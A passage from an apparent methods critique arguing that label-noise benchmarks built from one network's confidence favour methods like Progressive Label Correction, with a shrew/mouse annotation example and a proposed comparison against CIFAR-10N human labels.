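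In their CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues use one network to set the clean labels, measure how difficult each image is and flip labels. The flip rule makes wrong labels rare where this network is confident. A second network trained on the same images will probably be confident on many of the same ones. Progressive Label Correction relies on the second network's confident predictions, so the test comes close to guaranteeing the condition the method needs, that wrong labels are rare where those predictions are confident.

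People may often mislabel examples that a network trained on clean labels would classify confidently. Suppose annotators label 80% of shrews as mice. A network trained on the clean labels may recognise shrews with high confidence, so a rule that flips labels based on its confidence would almost never flip theirs. But a network trained on the annotators' labels would learn to classify shrews as mice, and label correction could then overwrite the few correct labels. An experiment with artificial flips would not reveal this failure, because it would leave almost all the shrew labels correct.

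The digit experiments have a milder version of the problem, because the hyperplane that determines the flips comes from least squares, which is almost the same method as ridge regression with a tiny penalty. Oyen and colleagues deliberately used a hash that is independent of the classifier, but the visual similarity it measures may have little to do with what annotators find difficult. The 2026 benchmark uses networks of four different designs, so the noise is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one of them, but the networks can still make the same mistakes where people would not.

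CIFAR-10N allows a more direct check because it has three human labels for each CIFAR-10 training image. Researchers could compare the images that an artificial rule tends to flip with those that people mislabelled. They could also match the rule's error rates to the human ones, class by class, and test whether the same training methods perform best under both kinds of noise.
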